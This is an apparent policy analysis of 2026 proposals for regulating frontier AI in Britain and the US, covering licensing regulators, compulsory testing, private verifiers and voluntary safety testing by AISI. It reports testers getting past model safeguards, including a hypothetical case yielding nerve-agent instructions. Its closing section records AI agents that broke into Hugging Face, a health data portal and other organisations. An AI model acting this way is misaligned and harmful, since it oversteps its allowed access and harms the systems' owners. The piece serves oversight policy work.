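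Developers told a Commons committee in autumn 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL, a British society for technology law, the evidence showed that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether its models meet it.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes to turn AISI into a licensing regulator. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence across many kinds of task. AISI would be independent but would sit under the science department, which Burnham has since abolished. It would issue three licences:

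- A training licence, for developers that want to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. They would have to explain how they would reduce the risks and shut the system down.
- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were.
- An application licence, for developers that build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

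The thresholds are low. The training licence would start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure that defines a frontier developer in New York. The compute licence would start at 10^17 operations per second, which about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips can perform, so many universities and ordinary companies would need one. A site of that size would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach the training threshold. A low compute threshold makes sense if a developer might spread one training run over many small sites, but it would also give the regulator many more applications to read.

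The regulator could also prohibit models of any size that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, break out of their designated environments or improve other AI systems. Developers could not build or deploy a system with worrying capabilities without a robust safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system would remain under control. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model.

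The ban on AI that improves AI would affect developers most. In November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. A regulator that enforced the ban as written would stop much of these companies' ordinary work. ControlAI would presumably welcome that, but a legislature that only wanted to supervise the work would need a narrower rule.

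For the United States, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes moving the national institute out of the Commerce Department and making it an independent agency. Commissioners would run it on staggered terms, with neither party holding more than half the seats plus one, and fees from the companies it regulated could fund it. The balance between the parties would protect the agency only if the president could not dismiss commissioners at will, which is the issue in the Slaughter case.

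### The Commons committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026 a committee of MPs from three parties proposed a regulator separate from AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) finds ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. The state has no legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently.
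4. Controls on training, testing, containment and use inside the company are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The state has no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. Victims have inadequate routes to compensation, and it is unclear who is liable.
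10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Half of these gaps limit what the state can learn. They concern access, verification, evidence before release, incident reports and whistleblowers, and a right to information could fill most of them. The committee wants more than that because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that the committee had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

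Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the limits. According to SCL, the regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training or tests, postpone or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control. The duty to prove safety would apply to designated high-risk systems, and a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

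Ministers might decide, for example, that no model may give someone without scientific training substantial help in making a pathogen. AISI would test whether a new model did so, and the regulator would decide whether the developer had broken the rule. This would address one of the main objections to giving AISI's engineers legal powers, which was that they would have to decide how much risk the public should bear. But separating AISI from the regulator would probably only partly protect developers' trust in AISI, because anything they told its testers could reach the regulator. The regulator would also have to interpret phrases such as "substantial help", and so would make part of a decision that belongs to ministers.

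The committee wants ministers to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Mondaq does not expect that session to open before late 2027, so the regulator probably could not start work before 2028.

A British regulator's reach would also be limited. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. The regulator could keep such a model off the British market but could not pause its training abroad. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, and asked ministers to publish within three months their aims for the 2027 G20 presidency.

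The government had already rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models, Mondaq reports. Twelve days after the committee's report, Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact", under which people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and "step in", according to 10 Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he hopes to secure it at the G20 summit in November 2027. He did not say which British authority would step in.

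### One regulator for every use of AI

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a regulator two months earlier, for different reasons. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals mainly with harms that AI already causes, such as sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition in public places, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee wants an AI Bill that bans the most dangerous uses and regulates the rest according to risk. It also objects that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses are often less able to prevent the harm.

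Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants "a single AI regulator" to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The regulator would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). It could therefore give orders to a model's developer, which a hospital or banking regulator cannot do.

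Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, add that a single regulator could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. They doubt that one body could understand every industry that uses AI. The objection is strong here, because software that profiles prisoners and a model that could help to make a pathogen need quite different testers. A single regulator could employ both kinds, but it would receive far more complaints about everyday systems, and these might take up most of its time.

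The government was due to reply by 14 November 2026, but does not appear to have done so publicly by the end of that month. Sobel accused the government of lacking urgency, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. He had also introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that could cause serious damage to UK security. That is easier to test than whether a system surpasses human intelligence, but a specialised hacking tool might also meet the definition. According to Mondaq, the bill was unlikely to get far without government support.

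### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker arrangement for the United States. It asks Congress to require an evaluation by CAISI before the public release of the most capable models, once the centre has enough staff and equipment. CAISI would assess a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

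The law would also give CAISI a deadline. If the centre missed it, for example because it had too few people or machines, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's plan does contain one incentive to wait, because federal agencies could not use a frontier system that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released an untested model would presumably lose federal customers until the test was complete, though a poor result would not necessarily bar the model from federal use.

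In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) argues that "mandatory" here comes close to meaning "advisory". She thinks disclosure and later liability could work for most of the framework, but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. She also objects to the deadline, because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She says Congress should either give CAISI enough funding for the number of models it has to test or allow it a limited extension when it runs out of time.

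Suppose CAISI can complete two evaluations a month and has 30 days for each. If five developers submit models in the same month, three can go on sale untested. A 30-day extension would let CAISI test two of those three if no more arrived, but the last could still go on sale untested. Developers that knew about the queue could try to avoid testing by submitting in a busy month. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects specialist staff to be harder to afford than computing.

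Khan accepts that it is legitimate to deny CAISI a veto to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public. But OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and Khan warns that if Congress did that first, New York's and California's rules could disappear years before CAISI was ready to replace them.

Developers disagree. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this. In September it called for national rules on when AI development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation*. TechRadar points out that costly rules can also help rich companies, which can afford to comply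 more easily than smaller rivals.

### A disputed model under each proposal

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on day 30. On day 20 the public evaluator reports that its testers got past the safeguards in 12 of 40 attempts and obtained usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer replies that the testers were chemists, that ordinary users would have failed, and that it would have closed the testers' accounts after the third attempt. The evaluator thinks a patient attacker would open new accounts. Another test could settle the question, but it would not finish until day 45.

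Under Britain's current arrangement, the developer can release the model on day 30 and might never have let AISI test it. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for pre-release testing, according to Mondaq.

OpenAI's plan would produce nearly the same result. If the legal deadline were also day 30, CAISI could recommend a stronger safeguard and the developer could reject it. The public would learn about the dispute, perhaps on the day the model became available. The second test could continue, but the developer wouldn't have to wait for it to finish before releasing the model.

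The regulator ControlAI proposes could make the developer wait. None of the three licences covers the release of the developer's own model, so the regulator would probably rely on conditions in the training licence or on the ban on systems without a robust safety case. If the model was already on sale, the AI Security Board could order its shutdown. The proposal includes no deadline for these decisions and no appeal procedure, so a developer that disagreed would have to go to the ordinary courts.

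Under the Commons committee's proposal, AISI would give its results to the regulator, which would compare them with the limit ministers had set. The regulator could delay the release until day 45 and then allow or prohibit it. The developer would have a right of challenge. The regulator proposed by the human rights committee could make the same decision, but it would be judging the results of its own test.

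| Design | Who decides | By when | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by AISI | Developer | Day 30, its own release date | Nobody can appeal against the release |
| OpenAI's compulsory CAISI test | Developer | Day 30, the assumed legal deadline | Nobody can appeal against the release |
| ControlAI's licences | Licensing regulator or its board | No deadline | Ordinary courts |
| Commons committee | Separate regulator, within ministers' limits | Day 45, if it waits for the second test | Right of challenge |
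| Human rights committee | Single regulator | Day 45, if it waits for the second test | Ordinary courts, unless the act creates another route |

### Keeping the power within limits

Mistaken bans are a serious risk, but requiring a second test would reduce them. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 models were dangerous, and one imperfect test flagged 9 of them along with 18 safe models. If the regulator could ban a model only when a second, equally accurate team also flagged it, the second test would on average confirm about 8 of the 9 dangerous models and about 4 of the 18 safe ones. The share of safe models among those banned would fall from two thirds to about one third, but about one additional dangerous model would go on sale. The improvement would be smaller if both teams used the same methods and so made the same mistakes. The law could allow a short pause after one warning and require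 the second test for a ban.

Deadlines can limit delay without removing the power to stop a release. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people may normally start 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA orders a hold. The FDA's silence counts as permission, as CAISI's would in OpenAI's plan, but the FDA can stop the trial if it finds a problem in time. American merger law also has an initial waiting period, usually 30 days, which the authorities can extend by asking for more information. They must then persuade a court to block the merger. One 15-day extension would be enough to finish the second test in the example. An AI law could then require the regulator either to allow the release or to prohibit it and publish its reasons.

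Critics also fear that governments will stop models for political reasons. Governments already have the means to stop them, such as the export controls that the United States used against Mythos and Fable. A licensing law could make such abuse harder if ministers had to publish general limits before they knew which company would break them, and Parliament had to approve those limits. The law should also forbid ministers from instructing the regulator about a particular model. Ministers could still set lenient limits to attract investment, but would have to defend them in public.

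ControlAI's plan concentrates power the most. One institution would test models, set the thresholds, grant the licences and order shutdowns, and a developer that had offended it would have no other body to turn to. The Commons committee's separation of roles is safer in this respect, but it needs more people who understand frontier models, and they are scarce. If nearly all of them worked at AISI, the regulator might have to accept whatever AISI told it. A narrow list of grounds for a ban would help under any design. If an act allowed bans only for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a court could overturn one that the regulator had really imposed because of what a chatbot said about the government.

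Thresholds determine how many companies are subject to this power. A compute threshold misses dangerous models that took little compute to train, so the regulator could also designate models by what they can do, as the Commons committee's provision for "high-risk systems" would allow. Ludlam and colleagues point out that developers keep updating AI after its release. Testing every update would overwhelm the regulator, so the committee's rule that only material changes trigger a new assessment would matter a great deal.

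An appeal has to be quick, and the judges have to understand the evidence. A British court reviewing a regulator's order normally asks whether the order was lawful and reasonable, not whether the regulator was right about the model. A specialist tribunal with access to confidential results could examine the tests themselves. The order should stay in force during the appeal, especially for an open-weight model, because people can copy the weights within hours of release, and nobody can recall them after that. The tribunal might have to decide within two weeks to be fair to the developer.

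## The case for licensed private verifiers

A regulator that can stop a release needs staff who understand frontier models, and there may not be enough of these people for the government to hire. Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want the government to license private verifiers instead and leave most of the testing to them. European countries already check many medical devices this way. A breast implant maker, for example, hires a private firm approved by a national authority and needs that firm's certificate before it can sell its implants.

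### Dean Ball's voluntary bargain

The American policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to protect developers from some lawsuits if they accept a private verifier. His scheme has five parts:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies with technical expertise and no ties to the industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part picks one of them. The body publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
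3. While the developer is certified, nobody can sue it under tort law, the law of wrongful harm, for what other people do by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards, or if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission reviews each verifier regularly and can revoke its licence, for instance for ignoring a developer's violations.

If a fraudster used a certified developer's AI agent to rob thousands of pensioners, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer. If the agent escaped from the developer's own tests and robbed them, they could still sue the developer.

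Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and no company could pay for all the harm people do with a telephone. But phone companies do not listen to calls and cut off the criminal ones, whereas AI developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Ball agrees that developers should take such precautions, but he wants experts to decide which ones are enough, because otherwise judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first safety standards through individual lawsuits.

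A developer would join only if the lawsuits it avoided were likely to cost more than the verifier's demands. A developer that expected to lose $40 million a year to misuse claims would accept $25 million in fees and extra safety work, but it would stay out if courts rarely blamed developers and it expected to lose only $10 million. Ball would consider weaker protection, for example by excluding incidents that cause more than $500 million in property damage, but expects that some such changes would discourage developers from joining.

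### Expertise, speed and competition

Ball expects a specialised private body to understand developers better than a general government agency would. He argues that a private body can organise itself around the work and adopt new technology sooner. It might, for instance, use AI agents to write new tests and monitor developers continuously. His argument does not depend on private bodies hiring better staff, because he thinks the British and American institutes have hired capable people.

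Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. Despite support from both parties, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had outdated computers and too little money. He thinks philanthropists would fund private bodies more generously.

Competition is the most distinctive part of Ball's case. A government regulator is a monopoly, so a developer cannot switch to another if it is slow or its rules are needlessly complicated. Several verifiers could try different methods, and some could specialise, for example in open-weight models. A single regulator would also give lawyers, doctors and media companies one place to lobby for rules against AI products that compete with them. Ball takes much of this from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.

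### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Competition improves a product when buyers want quality, but a developer buys a certificate for the legal protection and so may prefer the least demanding verifier.

Ball's answer is that if the commission revokes a careless verifier's licence after one client causes a disaster, all the verifier's other clients lose their protection too. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $5 million a year, and losing protection would cost that developer $200 million. The developer is then better off with a stricter verifier only if the lenient one has more than a 2.5% chance each year of losing its licence.

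The commission might not dare to revoke a verifier's licence if most leading developers had chosen that verifier, because doing so would expose all of them, including those that had behaved well. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with auditors. Only four large accounting firms remained after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial, apparently in part because they feared losing another firm. Gujarat's regulator could also decertify its pollution auditors, but many still wrote false reports for the plants that hired them.

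### State laws and federal bills

California came close to adopting Ball's bargain. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill originated with Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. In an early version, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, so a victim would have had to prove otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed this presumption. Under the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The state will approve verifiers but give developers little reason to hire one, although customers or insurers might ask for a verifier's report.

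Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Auditors must register by 2029. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Carahsoft. But the state does not license the auditors; it requires only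 that they be competent and financially independent of developers, although the developer presumably pays their fee.

The Illinois audit is also narrow. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, and recommends improvements. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so a developer whose framework commits it to little could pass easily.

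Connecticut will run a voluntary pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own standards. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in a civil case. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the pilot to HB 5222, but the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) lists it in SB 5. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 in May 2026, and the pilot starts in July 2027, according to the audit firm BABL AI.

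Neither federal proposal is law. The Great American AI Act, a draft that its sponsors split into eleven bills, proposed twice-yearly assessments by IVOs that CAISI would license. The FRONTIER Act (also called the FRONTIER AI Act), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, contains a similar scheme. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed its status as "introduced".

| Law or bill | Is verification compulsory? | Who chooses the verifier? | Who pays? | What follows a bad finding? |
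|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | The developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result | No set penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Presumably the developer | The attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Presumably the company, from the IVOs the state approves | Unclear | The company has no verification to cite in court |
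| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, at least every six months for the largest developers | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | The developer must respond, and the commerce secretary can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent |

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers the most access. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of the bill, developers would have to show licensed IVOs unredacted documents. Developers would have 14 days to respond to an IVO's findings, and the IVO would then have seven days to comment on the response. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to use a licensed IVO. Smaller frontier developers would need a yearly independent audit.

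With a six-month cycle, however, a model released a week after one assessment might not be assessed for almost half a year. The bill would also stop states from creating their own auditing requirements for developers, which could put Illinois's law in doubt.

### Government examiners first

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that gives private verifiers a smaller role. They could eventually check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but only the government would decide whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit deals mainly with whether developers follow their frameworks.

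ARI would begin with government examiners, because it sees no healthy market of verifiers yet. In a second phase, the developer would also choose an accredited IVO for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. In a third phase, the developer would choose one IVO and the government would assign another, and a large difference between their findings would lead to a review. The government would still do some examinations itself so that it could repeat a verifier's work and take over if the market failed.

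The reason for involving private verifiers is the amount of work. ARI lists five kinds of risk, so five developers would need 25 examinations in each round during the first phase. The third phase would involve 50 private examinations as well as the government's share.

Under ARI's proposal, developers would pay the IVOs through a fund run by the regulator, which would also cap the share of revenue an IVO could earn from any one developer. At a 25% cap, a verifier with no other business would need at least four clients. If the law covered only five developers, that verifier would have to work for nearly all of them, which would make the rotation of verifiers that ARI also proposes difficult. Verifiers could avoid this by finding other customers, such as banks that use AI.

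ARI also rejects Ball's central incentive, protection from lawsuits. Passing an examination would not give developers that protection, and ARI's plan would not need the incentive because developers could not opt out.

### Methods that are still immature

A licence is meant to assure the public that a verifier is competent, but nobody has agreed on how to measure competence in testing AI. Kalkar and colleagues point out that there are no institutions to certify AI evaluators and no established criteria for doing so. The few qualified people often share professional circles and opinions with the developers' staff, so competing verifiers might all overlook the same danger. BSA, a trade association for software companies, called California's framework premature, although it welcomed the amendments clarifying that nobody has to hire an IVO.

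Supporters reply that the profession will not develop unless somebody creates demand for it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare. Kalkar and colleagues would start by licensing verifiers for specific kinds of work, based on expertise and quality controls that a regulator can check now. Where methods are immature, verifiers could also report that the evidence was insufficient instead of passing or failing a model.

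Ball expects competition to reveal which methods work best, but that may take a long time if serious accidents are rare. For example, a careful verifier and a careless one might have five clients each. Each client of the careful verifier has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, while each client of the careless one has a 2% chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 78% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 60% chance, so customers could easily credit a verifier's skill for a clean record that was due to luck.

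Kalkar and colleagues suggest a quicker test of skill, borrowed from forensic laboratories, where examiners sometimes receive simulated cases among their ordinary work without knowing which ones they are. An AI regulator could likewise send verifiers a model with a hidden flaw and see who finds it. Somebody would have to build convincing test models, but the regulator could identify careless verifiers without waiting for an accident.

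### A public duty in private hands

Unelected private verifiers would help decide how much danger the public faces. Private certification can fail, as it did with breast implants in Europe. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. It had hired TÜV Rheinland, a private German firm, to certify its quality controls. The firm inspected the factory regularly after 1997 but missed the fraud, which French regulators discovered in 2010.

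TÜV Rheinland said the manufacturer had deceived it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that verifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices themselves, though they had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Under newer EU rules, verifiers must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

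The women could at least sue the verifier for negligence. Under the FRONTIER Act, victims could sue a licensed IVO only if its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more firms to become verifiers, since one missed danger could otherwise bankrupt them, but it would also give them less reason to be careful. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners were checking the same risks, and reduce it once the public relied mainly on the IVOs.

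In reply to the wider objection, Ball argues that the government would remain in charge because it could investigate verifiers and revoke their licences. But it would need its own experts to use those powers well. A commission that could not understand a verifier's tests might not learn that they were inadequate until after an accident.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have started to bring in private evaluators without waiting for a law. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies and give them access to models before release. Kalkar and colleagues describe this access as "employee-like". It could be much broader than the access outside testers usually get. An evaluator who is there every day can also ask about a problem while engineers are still working on it.

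Developers generally choose and pay the evaluators they commission. Anthropic set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture. Since December 2025, Accenture has also had a business group that helps customers adopt Anthropic's models, so it has an interest in their success. Control over publication is already causing disputes, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An evaluator working under a private contract can publish only what the contract allows. Illinois, by contrast, will require a public version of every audit.

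On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Each company would presumably hire its own auditor and agree with it on access and publication. Kalkar and colleagues fear that such self-regulation will devalue independent verification, because a company could advertise an audit whose questions it helped choose.

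### A common fund without a law

Koivula and Tlaie designed their voluntary fund to end these direct contracts. They modelled it on Germany's inspection associations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a body to inspect boilers, and it grew into the TÜV organisations, including TÜV Rheinland, which now check cars and medical devices.

An independent non-profit would run the AI fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide some of the initial money. The fund would set the requirements for assessors, and assessors would have a protected way to report interference. Insurers might eventually give developers a commercial reason to take part by offering lower premiums to those that had passed an assessment.

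Koivula and Tlaie calculate that a contribution of 0.05% of capital spending would raise $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion each. Their arithmetic is correct (the lower figure is $9.5 million before rounding), but they appear to use the companies' total capital spending. If only AI spending counted, a company that spent half of its $100 billion on AI would owe $25 million. A developer that rented its computing would owe very little.

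Koivula and Tlaie do not discuss what would happen if a contributor left. Suppose five companies spend a total of $300 billion a year on AI, with the largest spending $100 billion, and each contributes 0.05% of its spending. The fund would receive $150 million a year. If the largest company left, the fund would lose a third of its income, and the others would have to pay 0.075% to replace it. They might then leave too. The fund would probably also lose access to the departing company's models, since that access would also have been voluntary.

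The clothing industry has found a partial solution. After the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people, many brands joined an accord to pay for independent factory inspections. Joining was voluntary, but the brands that signed accepted legally binding duties for five years. Unions later took two brands to arbitration for not doing enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired, and one of them settled for $2.3 million in 2018.

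AI developers could sign a similar contract. If the largest company in the example left after two years of a five-year contract, it would still owe about $150 million, which would give the fund time to find other funding. The contract could also require the company to keep providing access for the full five years. A developer that expected bad reports could still refuse to sign.

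## Whether voluntary cooperation is enough and what legal powers would cost

Developers can decline private verification unless a law requires it, and no law requires them to let AISI test their models. Supporters of voluntary testing think a developer shows more to a trusted partner than it would to an inspector. Critics reply that the developer, or its government, can end the partnership at any time. There is evidence for both views in AISI's first three years.

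### What AISI has obtained by asking

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear what they had agreed to share. In April 2024 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart agreed to test models together and share access to them. The table lists some of the better-documented cases since then.

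| Date | Model | When AISI got access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release | AISI shared its results with the American institute |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | After release, according to TIME | Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Before release | Google named AISI among its outside testers |
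| April 2026 | Claude Mythos | Before release | AISI published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Before release | OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not before release | Anthropic limited the model to American organisations |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | By 12 October, before wider release | AISI was still testing it when the minister spoke |

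In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google had for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that, for commercial and security reasons, the government did not comment on which models AISI could test, according to Parallel Parliament. Nobody outside government can therefore work out how often developers refuse access. AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, but whether that is a good record depends on how many others developers withheld.

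AISI has deep access to some models. In 2025 OpenAI gave its testers versions of its models without some of their protections and let them read the reasoning of an automated safety monitor. But AISI does not learn how developers build and train their leading models, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star. Its testers can find out that a model gives good advice on making a poison but may not be able to tell which training data gave it that ability.

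Developers often act on what AISI finds. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had fixed many weaknesses before release, according to Parallel Parliament. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that one attack discovered by the British and American testers had led it to redesign its safeguards rather than only block that attack. AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI found that its testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time needed to find a method that worked for all kinds of forbidden request had risen from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Developers have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, so not all of that improvement is due to AISI.

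These repairs did not require anyone to give up a major launch. It is still unclear whether Anthropic fixed, before launching Mythos and Fable, the weaknesses AISI reportedly found in them. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained in the Commons that AISI's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). That is weak evidence against the testing, because ministers will not say whether xAI let AISI test Grok.

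### Why access lapsed in September 2026

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI had been unable to test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

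The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* adds that AISI could test Mythos 5 even though the US government had restricted that model to selected American organisations. The policy may have been newer than the official suggested, or AISI may have had an exemption and then lost it. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after a security failure, which could have contributed, but the company gave AISI no explanation, Bloomberg reported.

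The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models. He credited weeks of talks, including a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1, which the company had already withheld in early September. Narayan did not say whether AISI could now test it.

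Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But Narayan admitted that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The episode shows that voluntary access is fragile, but a British right to information might not have prevented the lapse. Even if Britain could have fined Anthropic for withholding the model, the White House could have punished the company for sharing it. Anthropic would probably have obeyed the government that could stop its exports. An agreement between the two governments would have addressed the actual obstacle.

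### How long the public waited to hear about incidents

Voluntary cooperation also covers what developers disclose when something goes wrong. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems several times, and the public learned about these incidents in different ways.

| Incident | When it happened | First public account | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
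| Claude models breached three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health data portal | June | 23 September | Australian officials |

Hugging Face could report the break-in quickly because it was the victim. But only OpenAI had the logs that connected the attack to its agents, and it did not find the link until 20 July. OpenAI, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. METR and Redwood are private organisations with no legal right to the logs, so they needed OpenAI's permission to see them.

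The Australian case took about three months to become public, going by the dates in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Australian officials may have known earlier. Anthropic may also have warned victims or a government privately before it told the public.

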